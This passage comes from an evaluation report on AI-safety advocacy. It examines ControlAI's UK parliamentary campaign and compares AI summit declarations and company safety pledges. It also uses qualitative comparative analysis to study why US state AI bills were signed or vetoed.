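The briefings also seem to explain only some of the signatures. If 160 politicians had meetings and none was already a supporter, about 78 would have signed afterwards. The other 47 or so presumably signed by email or before their meeting. Members of the public also emailed politicians using ControlAI's tools, but the evaluators credit those emails with only five to ten signatures. Many signatories may therefore have needed little persuading.

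### Recalculating the rates

The evaluators calculated that ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year, or 31 for each member of its parliamentary staff. They found only two campaigns that recruited about as fast: the People's Pledge, which called in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. They judged the closest match to ControlAI to be Zero Hour, a small group that has campaigned for a climate and nature bill since 2020, and found that it recruited politicians half as fast.

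The totals for the People's Pledge and the Big Ask include only MPs, Zero Hour's includes MPs and peers, and ControlAI's includes MPs, peers and devolved politicians. The table shows rates recalculated from the evaluators' figures, first for everyone they counted and then for MPs alone. Half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are assumed to be MPs.

| Campaign | Everyone counted, per year | Per parliamentary staff member | MPs only, per year | Per parliamentary staff member |
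|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | 31 | 35 | 12 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 22–45 | 35 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 17–29 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 6–12 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI signed up MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ControlAI, because its staff chose to spend part of their time on peers and devolved politicians. If we count all 93 Westminster signatories, ControlAI gained 70 a year, well ahead of Zero Hour, but only 23 per staff member.

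The evaluators claim that briefings produced more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour's methods, but this is doubtful even by their own estimate that Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament. ControlAI got more endorsements per staff member if Zero Hour had two people, but fewer if it had one.

The rates also cover different periods: the first sixteen months for ControlAI, five and a half years for Zero Hour, and forty years for Results UK, an international development charity. Campaigns probably recruit the most willing politicians first, and supporters who retire or lose their seats drop off the list. The Conservative Environment Network, for example, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Dividing an old campaign's current list by its age will therefore understate how fast it recruited early on. A fairer comparison would use the first sixteen months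 of every campaign.

The rate also depends slightly on the start date. ControlAI says its briefings began in November 2024, which would make the period about eighteen months and the rate 83 a year.

The evaluators acknowledge that all eight comparison campaigns were well known and relatively successful. This makes the test of speed harder for ControlAI, since the average campaign presumably does worse. But we can't use the comparison to estimate how often signatures lead to a law, because a campaign that collected a hundred names in a year and then achieved nothing would probably not be famous enough to be included.

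The comparison supports a narrower claim, that ControlAI recruited quickly for a team of three with no contacts. It is less clear how much its method contributed. In the UK, ControlAI held about 40 meetings a year per staff member. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or about 133 a year. The Canadian rate may be higher because politicians there are easier to reach, because ControlAI had improved with practice, or because the subject had become more prominent by then.

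### What the signatures committed politicians to

The evaluators rate ControlAI's request as a high level of commitment, but the wording of its *Campaign Statement* is milder than that rating suggests. On extinction, the statement says only that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk a global priority, which a politician could accept without sharing their view. Signatories do commit to the belief that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". They also ask the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has already promised for the most powerful systems, so members of the governing party were only asking their own government to keep a promise.

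The Big Ask counted MPs who signed an Early Day Motion, which the evaluators describe as a low-commitment action, although their table rates the campaign's request as moderate to high. mySociety, a charity that publishes parliamentary data, describes these motions as an internal petition service for MPs and says that open letters serve a similar function. ControlAI's statement seems to belong in the same category, though signing it may take slightly more commitment because ControlAI displays supporters' names and photographs on its website.

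A critic on the forum LessWrong (*The spectre haunting the AI safety community*) picked five MPs at random from the signatories and searched for what they had said about AI. Only one, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments on subjects such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate.

Five MPs is a very small sample. If half of all signatories had spoken publicly about superintelligence, a random five would still include at most one who had about 19% of the time. But the evaluators' own figures also suggest that few signatories spoke out. They report 20 public statements about extinction risk as a result of the briefings, so even if a different signatory made each one, only 16% of signatories made a statement.

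### Evaluators with ties to the campaign

A tie to the campaign can bias evaluators' judgements, though it doesn't make their evaluation wrong. A reader can check for bias by listing those judgements and asking whom each one favours.

Several of the evaluators' choices favour ControlAI, including counting devolved politicians, rating its request as demanding, and measuring efficiency by parliamentary staff alone. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees in total, which would give 6 to 10 signatories per employee per year, compared with about 15 to 22 for the People's Pledge. This measure is too harsh, however, because some of ControlAI's employees worked on other countries. Choosing successful campaigns for comparison also works against ControlAI. The evaluators state that sign-ups are not policy impact, and that some politicians might have reached similar views without a briefing.

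So the judgements favour ControlAI, but lgonza and the co-author published enough of their figures for readers to correct much of the bias. Readers can't correct the data that came from ControlAI in the same way. Anyone can look up the signatories, but only ControlAI knows how many people its staff met and how many of those were already supporters.

The next evaluator with similar ties could adopt some easy safeguards, such as choosing the comparators and counting rules before collecting any numbers, and asking an outsider to rate each campaign's request without knowing who made it. If the campaign comments on a draft, the evaluator could also publish a list of the changes it requested.

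### What became of the amendment and the promised law

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and eleven other MPs sponsored it. Under the text on UK Parliament's page for *Amendment NC12*, ministers could have gained "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

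There is good evidence that ControlAI contributed to the proposal. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with Sobel on the proposal, and Computer Weekly also named the group as a backer.

MPs debated Sobel's amendment with many others on 16 June 2026, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They did not vote on it that day, but voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, as Valerie Vaz MP's page on the bill (2026) records. The bill then passed the Commons. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, another ControlAI supporter, proposed similar powers, as reported in IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

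On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban the development and use of superintelligent AI. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had signed a letter supporting the bill. ControlAI published the letter. The signatories also asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to seek an international agreement while the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

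An evaluator could test how much the earlier signatures meant by comparing the names on the statement with those on the letter, because a ban is a far bigger demand than regulation the government had already promised. If most of the 70 who signed the letter had also signed the statement, many of ControlAI's signatories were willing to go further when asked.

The promised regulation had not arrived by late 2026. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI. The announcement of his remarks, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), promises a Cabinet committee on AI and a G20 agreement on AI safety. It says the government will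 pass the cyber security bill, but mentions neither a shutdown power nor a frontier AI bill.

The G20 promise resembles one of the letter's requests and came eleven weeks after it, so the claim that ControlAI's campaign contributed passes a hoop test. But there are strong rival explanations. According to the announcement, Burnham's concern came from recent conversations with the heads of AI companies and with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Other pressure was growing too. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported that Parliament's human rights committee had called for such a law in September, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that US lawmakers were also seeking a ban.

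Burnham's proposal was also much weaker than a ban. The most useful record would be the government's early plans for its G20 presidency. If AI safety was already at the top of the agenda before the signatories sent their letter on 11 September, the letter did not put it there.

### From signatures to value for money

The evaluators conclude that funding ControlAI is "among the most cost-effective interventions" for people worried about extinction from superintelligent AI. A fast rate of recruitment is a long way from that conclusion. To get there, they would also need evidence on these points:

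- **What the signatures cost.** The comparison measures staff and time, not money.
- **Whether support lasts.** Signatories may lose their seats, or vote with their party when the issue reaches a bill.
- **Whether backbenchers move ministers.** The evaluators counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and about one with ControlAI. Such counts measure access, not influence, but ministers decide what goes into government bills.
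- **Whether a UK law would reduce the risk.** Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China.
- **What more money would achieve.** The next hundred politicians may be much harder to recruit than the first.
- **How the alternatives compare.** None of the eight comparators works on AI.

The most basic gap is that the comparison includes no other AI safety work, such as technical research, which is what a donor worried about extinction would be weighing against ControlAI. ControlAI may be an excellent use of that donor's money, but comparing it with a campaign for an EU referendum can't show whether it is.

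### Interviews with people who don't know the subject

Bellwether interviews could help an evaluator learn more about whether the campaign reached beyond its signatories. The interviewees are influential people who follow politics broadly, such as political editors, senior officials and party advisers. The interviewer tells them the policy field but not the issue under study, because people who know that an interview is about superintelligence will tend to say it matters. If they raise superintelligence unprompted, it has probably become part of the political agenda.

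For ControlAI, an evaluator with no ties to the group might interview 24 people who had not signed its statement. Half would work on technology policy and half would not, because specialists are likely to know about the issue anyway. The invitation would truthfully describe the subject as UK technology policy. The interviewer would ask:

1. Which technology issues will take up most of Parliament's time over the next two years?
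2. What do your colleagues worry about most when they discuss AI?
3. Do you expect a new AI law before the next election, and what would it contain?
4. Whose arguments about AI have changed your mind, or a colleague's?
5. How likely is each of these to become law within five years: labels on AI-generated images, payment for artists whose work trains AI, binding rules for the most powerful models, a ban on superintelligent AI?
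6. Which of these organisations have you heard from about AI?

The last two questions reveal what the study is about, so they have to come at the end. The list in question 6 would include ControlAI. It would also include an invented organisation, like the placebo in the Brookings study of education advocacy, to measure how often people claim to recognise a name they have never heard.

If several of the non-specialists brought up losing control of AI in their first answers, the issue would have spread well beyond ControlAI's list. Their answers to question 4 might help explain why. If a minister's adviser recalled a colleague coming back worried from a ControlAI briefing, that would be evidence that the campaign contributed, whereas citing a news story about an AI agent hacking a company would be evidence for a rival explanation.

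The best time for the first round of interviews was late 2024, before the briefings began. After Burnham's remarks in November 2026, many people in Westminster would mention control over AI even if they had never heard of ControlAI. The interviewer could ask interviewees when they first took the idea seriously, but people often misremember this. Repeating question 5 a year later, to see whether they had come to think binding rules or a ban more likely, would be more reliable.

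## International AI summits and their declarations

Andy Burnham promised a G20 agreement, which would add to existing international texts on AI safety. Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and each produced a non-binding declaration.

A summit can produce wording in a declaration, a pledge by companies or a new institution, and it can change what governments and companies do afterwards. Wording is the easiest of these to check, but it may change nothing else. At Seoul in 2024, governments said they aimed to propose thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement the week before that summit and found no mention of thresholds in it. An evaluator using outcome harvesting, which counts only changes in what people do, would give the Seoul wording little weight.

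### Who signed what

| Meeting | Main text | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No country that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration by leaders | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, with more joining later | Not applicable |
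| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, including China | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI power |
| Paris, November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | At first, 6 countries and 10 companies | The US, China, Google and Meta |

The Bletchley figures come from James and Suleiman's *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (2023), and those for the two government texts at Seoul come from the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris count comes from the Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), and the New Delhi count comes from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

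The number of signatures on a declaration is a poor guide to what the signatories agreed to do. The New Delhi Declaration has the most signatures, but it uses the word "voluntary" ten times, according to the copy in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). In most of its sections, governments only "take note of" or "recognize" a platform or a set of principles. CPPR's *India AI Summit* reports that thirteen companies endorsed a separate set of commitments drawn up by the Indian government.

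The Paris Call came from a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary took part, but the US did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Sakana AI was missing from its list of nine companies.

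### The founding of the UK AI Safety Institute

*From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026), a review of the summits, credits Bletchley with "producing safety institutes". The best case for testing this is the UK's own institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. As an illustration, this section uses public sources to test the claim that the summit was one of the causes of the institute.

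| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The government creates a taskforce on AI foundation models |
| May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Early June | Sunak announces that the UK will host an AI summit |
| 13 June | Tony Blair and William Hague propose a national AI laboratory |
| Later in June | The investor Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair |
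| September | The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Late October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley, and the UK launches the institute on the second day |

The main rival explanation is that the government would have built the institute anyway, and the dates support much of it. The taskforce existed before anyone announced a summit. By June it had £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the change in November as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing", with the same chair and advisers. Bletchley therefore didn't create the UK's state team for testing frontier models. At most it helped make that team permanent, gave it an international role or brought the decision forward.

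The rival explanation accounts less well for the decision to make the taskforce permanent. The government had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which was temporary, so ministers could have let this one lapse too, or waited another year. Sunak announced the institute the week before the summit, as the MP Julia Lopez noted on her website. The discussions at Bletchley therefore cannot have caused the decision, but the preparations for them might have, because a host wants something to announce. Ministers may also have decided months earlier and held back the news.

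Several people and groups claim a part in the institute or get credit for one.

| Who | Basis for the credit | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak's government | It created the taskforce and made it permanent | Strong, since the decisions were its own |
| Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur with several government roles | TIME reports that he helped design the taskforce and led the summit negotiations | Good for the taskforce; less clear for its permanence |
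| Heads of AI companies | They met Sunak in May and praised the institute at its launch | Weak, since the taskforce came before the meeting and the praise after the decision |
| Blair and Hague | They asked for a laboratory to "test, understand and control safe AI" | Weak for the institute, and the dates rule it out for the taskforce |
| Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good | Byline Times (2023) reported that the taskforce included some of them | Moderate for its priorities, weak for its existence |

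Blair and Hague's claim to influence looks stronger than it is because their proposal resembles what the government built. They published *A New National Purpose* (2023) two months after the taskforce began, though four months before Sunak announced the institute. The government also did not adopt all of their proposal. According to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*, they wanted to wind down the functions of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, but the government said the new institute would work closely with it.

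The credit given to effective altruists is unusual because it comes from a critic, Byline Times, which objected that the taskforce and the summit were putting future dangers ahead of present harms. Opponents have no wish to flatter a movement, but they may exaggerate its influence to make the government look captured. Having some members on the staff also doesn't show who persuaded ministers to create the taskforce.

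Bhatt refers to "institutes" in the plural, so the claim needs separate evidence for each country. TIME says the US, Singapore and Japan emulated the UK. But the British press release of 2 November announces a partnership with a US AI Safety Institute, so the US must have planned its institute before the British one opened. The US may have been copying the taskforce, responding to the coming summit or following its own plans.

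There is moderate evidence that the Bletchley summit helped the UK's institute become permanent when it did, but only weak evidence that any outside group helped. The most useful record would be the paper ministers relied on when they approved a permanent body. If they approved it before planning the summit, the summit contributed little more than publicity. Treasury officials would be good to interview because they usually have reasons to resist permanent spending and would remember which argument persuaded them.

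### The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks

At Seoul, 16 companies promised that before the Paris summit of February 2025 they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. They included most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each framework has to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds.

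The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that leading developers would publish their frameworks "unless they have already done so". Three developers already had, so an evaluator who credits the pledge with every framework would be counting some that predate it.

| First framework published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
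| Later in 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, and xAI with a draft |
| Compliance by the deadline unclear | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

At least ten of the original signatories had published something by the end of the month of the Paris summit, but by the usual way of counting, the Seoul summit could have prompted at most seven of them to do so. An evaluator would need to search company websites in several languages and decide what qualifies as a framework before recording that any of the other six signatories broke its promise.

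A summit may have influenced a company's framework even if the framework came out first. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul meeting opened, when it very probably knew what the pledge would contain. The right date for comparison is when a company first heard about the request, and for Seoul that date is not public. Bletchley raises the same problem. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, a minister said the government had encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies before that summit. Anthropic published its policy about six weeks before Bletchley, so British officials may have influenced it, or Anthropic may have acted before they asked.

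The timing of the later frameworks is better evidence that the pledge had an effect. The companies had almost nine months, and six of them published in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Meta published its framework on 3 February, a week before the summit. If the companies had been responding only to customers or competitors, the dates would probably have been more scattered. Pressure from the host doesn't explain the cluster well either. France had largely dropped the subject of risk by then, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that presentations on companies' frameworks took place in hotels around Paris, away from the summit.

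So there is good evidence that the Seoul pledge affected when these companies published, but it is harder to say whether they would ever have published without it. California's SB 53, signed seven months after the deadline, would have required the largest of them to publish, so the pledge may have brought their publication forward by only a year or so. The pledge may also have contributed slightly to that law, since companies' existing practices had probably weakened resistance to it.

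A company can also publish a framework without following it. To judge whether the Seoul summit changed what companies did, an evaluator should look for a decision that went differently, such as a release delayed because a test crossed one of the company's thresholds. Former safety staff could say when their company began its first draft of the framework, whether anyone cited the pledge to get it approved, and which tests the company started or stopped as a result. A nearly finished draft from early 2024, before the summit, would suggest that the company had relabelled its existing plans.

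The Paris Call raises the same problem. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", a promise they could keep without changing anything. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and on this clause it seems right. The promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use, is firmer, because an outsider with enough access could check whether a mechanism exists and works.

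### Why summits are harder to judge than bills

Officials negotiate summit declarations in private, and the public usually sees only the final version or a leaked one. Nobody publishes a list of the changes with a reason for them, as committee staff did when California's legislature narrowed SB 53.

Much of a summit declaration's text is settled before the leaders arrive. A restricted draft of the New Delhi Declaration, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dates from 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met, and the final text differs from it only in minor spelling and grammar corrections. Campaigners who lobbied delegates in New Delhi therefore had no visible effect on the wording, and an evaluator should look at what they did in January. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration came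 out late on a Saturday, a day later than observers had expected. Since the wording had barely changed, the delay was more likely about who would sign.

Even small differences between versions of a declaration can be impossible to trace. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas in which signatories want immediate results. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), adds "verification", as does the Dutch one. Verification matters a great deal to groups that want governments to check what companies do. Someone either added the word late or dropped it, and a group that had lobbied for it couldn't prove from the texts alone that it had influenced the wording.

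Consensus also makes influence harder to see. Suppose three governments are negotiating a declaration, and they would accept at most eight, six and two firm commitments. If all three have to sign, the text will contain two. Persuading the keenest government to accept ten would not change the text, but persuading the most reluctant one to accept four would double the number of commitments. The host could instead proceed without the most reluctant government and get six commitments with one fewer signature. Evaluators who look only at the text will therefore miss successful work on governments that were already willing. If they only count signatures, they will miss the commitments the host gave up to get them.

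The summits have no recorded votes, so refusing to sign is the closest a government can come to voting against a declaration. The UK said it refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris about excessive regulation, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The UK may have meant what it said, or it may have wanted to stay close to Washington, and its stated reason is consistent with both.

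Host governments have an interest in their summits' success. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the Bletchley Declaration "a landmark agreement". The press release for the institute describes two days of praise and lists many tributes from governments and companies, including the German government's remark that it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's foundation.

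Although the talks are closed, some records of them are fairly easy to find. The Austrian Parliament's public register lists EU documents on the New Delhi talks, including the Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January. An evaluator could use such registers to learn when drafts circulated, then request the drafts and governments' comments on them. The best interviews would be with negotiators from the most reluctant governments, since they know which clauses they removed and what, if anything, changed their minds.

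### Predictions registered before a summit

After a summit, its outcome will look inevitable to some people and surprising to others. An evaluator can avoid this problem by writing down specific questions before the summit, getting probabilities from people with no stake in the answers, and publishing them with a date.

Transformer's article on the Paris draft provided an informal baseline. Before the summit, Transformer judged that American officials were unlikely to sign, and they didn't. Since an outsider could foresee the refusal from a draft dated 30 January, nobody who lobbied the Americans at the summit deserves much credit or blame for it. The article also shows why a baseline shouldn't come from people who are trying to influence the decision. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK institute, told Transformer that if the US refused, the UK should strongly consider refusing too.

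The next opportunity may be the G20 in 2027, since the UK wants to promote international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The questions might include:

- Will the leaders' declaration mention losing control of AI systems?
- Will both the US and China endorse it?
- Will it set a date for governments to start sharing reports of serious AI incidents?

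To connect the answers with a particular campaign, the evaluator needs two forecasts for each question, one assuming that the campaign goes ahead and one assuming that it doesn't. If the outcome then happens, and the campaign could not have made it less likely:

probability that the campaign made the difference = (chance with the campaign − chance without it) ÷ chance with the campaign

Suppose forecasters give the incident-reporting date a 50% chance of appearing with the campaign and 30% without it. In 100 such summits, the date would appear in 50, and in 30 of those it would have appeared anyway. If the date does appear, the probability that the campaign made the difference is therefore 40%. With forecasts of 92% and 90%, it would be about 2%.

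This calculation is only as accurate as the forecasts. An evaluator can check over many questions whether outcomes that forecasters rated at 50% happened about half the time, but can't do the same for forecasts of what would happen without the campaign, because the campaign goes ahead. The forecasters also need to know roughly what the campaign plans to do, which many campaigns would rather keep private. Even so, a forecast registered in advance is better than a guess made afterwards by someone who knows the result.

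Company pledges need a simpler baseline, a record of what each signatory was doing before it signed. For the Paris Call, an evaluator could still ask Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the others which models outsiders had tested and what shutdown mechanisms were in place by 9 November 2026. A year later, the evaluator could count only what had changed since that date.

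## Comparing many AI bills with qualitative comparative analysis

Contribution analysis and process tracing explain one decision at a time. A funder that supports campaigns in a dozen states will also want to know what the successful bills had in common. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, looks for combinations of conditions associated with an outcome. It works best with about 10 to 50 cases, which are too many to compare informally and too few for most statistical methods. Because it allows several combinations to lead to the same result, it suits outcomes that come from causal packages.

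### The steps

Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, describe a process that researchers usually have to repeat. In outline, they:

1. Choose an outcome, and cases in which it could have happened.
2. Choose a few conditions that might explain it.
3. Score each case on each condition and on the outcome, either as 1 or 0 or as a degree in between.
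4. Test whether any condition is necessary for the outcome.
5. List every possible combination of conditions in a "truth table" and record how often the outcome occurred in each.
6. Simplify the combinations that reliably go with the outcome.
7. Go back to the cases to find out why, and repeat the analysis for cases where the outcome did not happen.

The table below scores nine state bills as an illustration. Each passed at least one chamber, so it had a realistic chance of being signed. The outcome is whether the governor signed the bill. The three conditions are whether the bill mainly requires companies to disclose information, whether a leading AI developer publicly endorsed it before the governor decided, and whether the governor's office helped write the text. Unclear cases get a 0.

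| Bill | Disclosure | Endorsement | Governor's help | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| Colorado SB 205 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Signed, May 2024; legislators later postponed its start |
| Texas HB 149 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Signed, June 2025 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Vetoed, March 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passed the Senate but got no House vote; a 2025 version met the same end |
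| Illinois SB 315 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Signed, 2026 |
| New York bill on AI accuracy warnings | 1 | 0 | 0 | Vetoed, November 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as rewritten | 1 | 0 | 1 | Signed, December 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Signed, September 2025 |

The Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut bills aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. The Texas law bans a few uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves.

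### Simplifying the truth table

With N yes-or-no conditions there are 2^N possible combinations, so three conditions give eight rows.

| Disclosure | Endorsement | Governor's help | Bills | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | SB 1047, Colorado, Texas, Virginia, Connecticut | 2 of 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Illinois | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | New York accuracy warnings | 0 of 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | RAISE Act | 1 of 1 |
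| 1 | 1 | 1 | SB 53 | 1 of 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | None | Unknown |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None | Unknown |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None | Unknown |

The top row is a contradiction, meaning cases with the same scores had different outcomes. Rubinson and Ragin take contradictions as a reason to look for a scoring error or a missing condition. They advise against counting a row as leading to the outcome if the outcome occurred in fewer than 80% of its cases. That leaves the rows for Illinois, the RAISE Act and SB 53.

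The rows for the RAISE Act and SB 53 differ only in endorsement, and both bills became law. Endorsement therefore seems irrelevant when a disclosure bill has the governor's help, so we can drop it from that combination. No other signed bill differs from the Illinois bill in only one condition, so the Illinois combination keeps all its conditions. This leaves two combinations that led to a signature: a disclosure bill with the governor's help, and a stricter bill with an endorsement and no help from the governor.

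The second recipe is odd because it is hard to see how the governor's absence could have helped the Illinois bill. Researchers must make assumptions about the empty rows to simplify the recipe.

| Solution | Assumption about the empty rows | Recipes for a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | None | Disclosure with the governor's help; or endorsement of a stricter bill without the governor's help |
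| Intermediate | Adding a helpful condition to a successful combination would not have stopped the signature | Disclosure with the governor's help; or endorsement |
| Parsimonious | Whatever makes the answer shortest | The governor's help; or endorsement |

No strict bill in the table had a governor's help, so the nine bills don't test whether that help is enough to get a strict bill signed. A campaigner who read only the parsimonious solution would conclude that it is. Glaesser (2023), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, reports that researchers still debate the merits of the three solutions. Rubinson and Ragin generally prefer the intermediate one when earlier research gives good grounds for the assumptions, but here the assumptions rest mostly on common sense.

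The analysis for bills that failed gives only one combination of conditions, a disclosure bill with neither an endorsement nor the governor's help, and this result rests on one veto in New York.

### Consistency and coverage

When testing sufficiency, researchers measure a recipe's consistency and coverage. Consistency is the share of cases with the recipe that had the outcome. Governors signed both of the endorsed bills, so endorsement has a consistency of 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that had the recipe. Governors signed five bills in all, so endorsement has a coverage of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The two recipes in the intermediate solution together cover three of the five signed bills, leaving those in Colorado and Texas unexplained.

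The formulas for consistency and coverage swap when testing for necessity, so consistency becomes the share of signed bills that had a given condition. The usual threshold is 0.9. Of the five signed bills, only two had an endorsement, two were disclosure bills and two had the governor's help. Each condition therefore had a consistency of 0.4, and none was necessary.

A perfect score is weak evidence with so few cases. Ragin warned in *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006) that even three successes out of three may be due to chance. If endorsements were unrelated to signatures, the probability that both endorsed bills would be among the five signed would be 5/9 × 4/8, or about 28%.

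When researchers score cases by degree, X is a case's score on the condition, Y is its score on the outcome, and min(X, Y) is the smaller of the two. The measures of sufficiency become:

consistency = sum of min(X, Y) ÷ sum of X

coverage = sum of min(X, Y) ÷ sum of Y

In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) used such scores to study why some countries spread responsibility for governing AI among many bodies while others concentrate it in central government. One of their conditions was strong AI research capacity.

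| Country | Research capacity (X) | Decentralised governance (Y) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| France | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| India | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Brazil | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Russia | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Sum** | **3.38** | **3.76** | **2.91** |

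Consistency is 2.91 ÷ 3.38 = 0.86, and coverage is 2.91 ÷ 3.76 = 0.77. Singapore accounts for most of the shortfall in consistency because it has fairly strong research but centralised governance.

These figures depend heavily on the scores. Sun and Chen rated China as the most decentralised of the eight, partly because their measure counts local AI policies and openly released models. Someone who considered China centralised and gave it 0.2 would get a consistency of only 0.68, too low to call research capacity sufficient. When Sun and Chen raised the required consistency of each row from 0.80 to 0.85, the recipe for decentralised governance gained a condition, high ethical risk, and its coverage fell to 0.53.

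They also found that high income was necessary for decentralised governance, with a consistency of 0.96. But seven of their eight countries were more in than out of the high-income group, so high income would have seemed necessary for almost any outcome. Ragin illustrates this kind of trivial necessary condition with the example that nearly all American heroin addicts once drank milk.

### How easily the result changes

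Several scores in the table of nine bills are debatable. Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support, and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, said California should probably pass it. An evaluator could reasonably count that as an endorsement. The RAISE Act's scores describe the text Governor Hochul negotiated, not the stricter version the legislature passed without her help in June 2025. In Illinois, the governor's role in the negotiations is unclear.

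| One change to the scores | Parsimonious solution |
|---|---|
| None | Endorsement; or the governor's help |
| SB 1047 had an endorsement | The governor's help |
| The governor helped to write Illinois SB 315 | The governor's help |
| The RAISE Act scored as passed in June | Endorsement |

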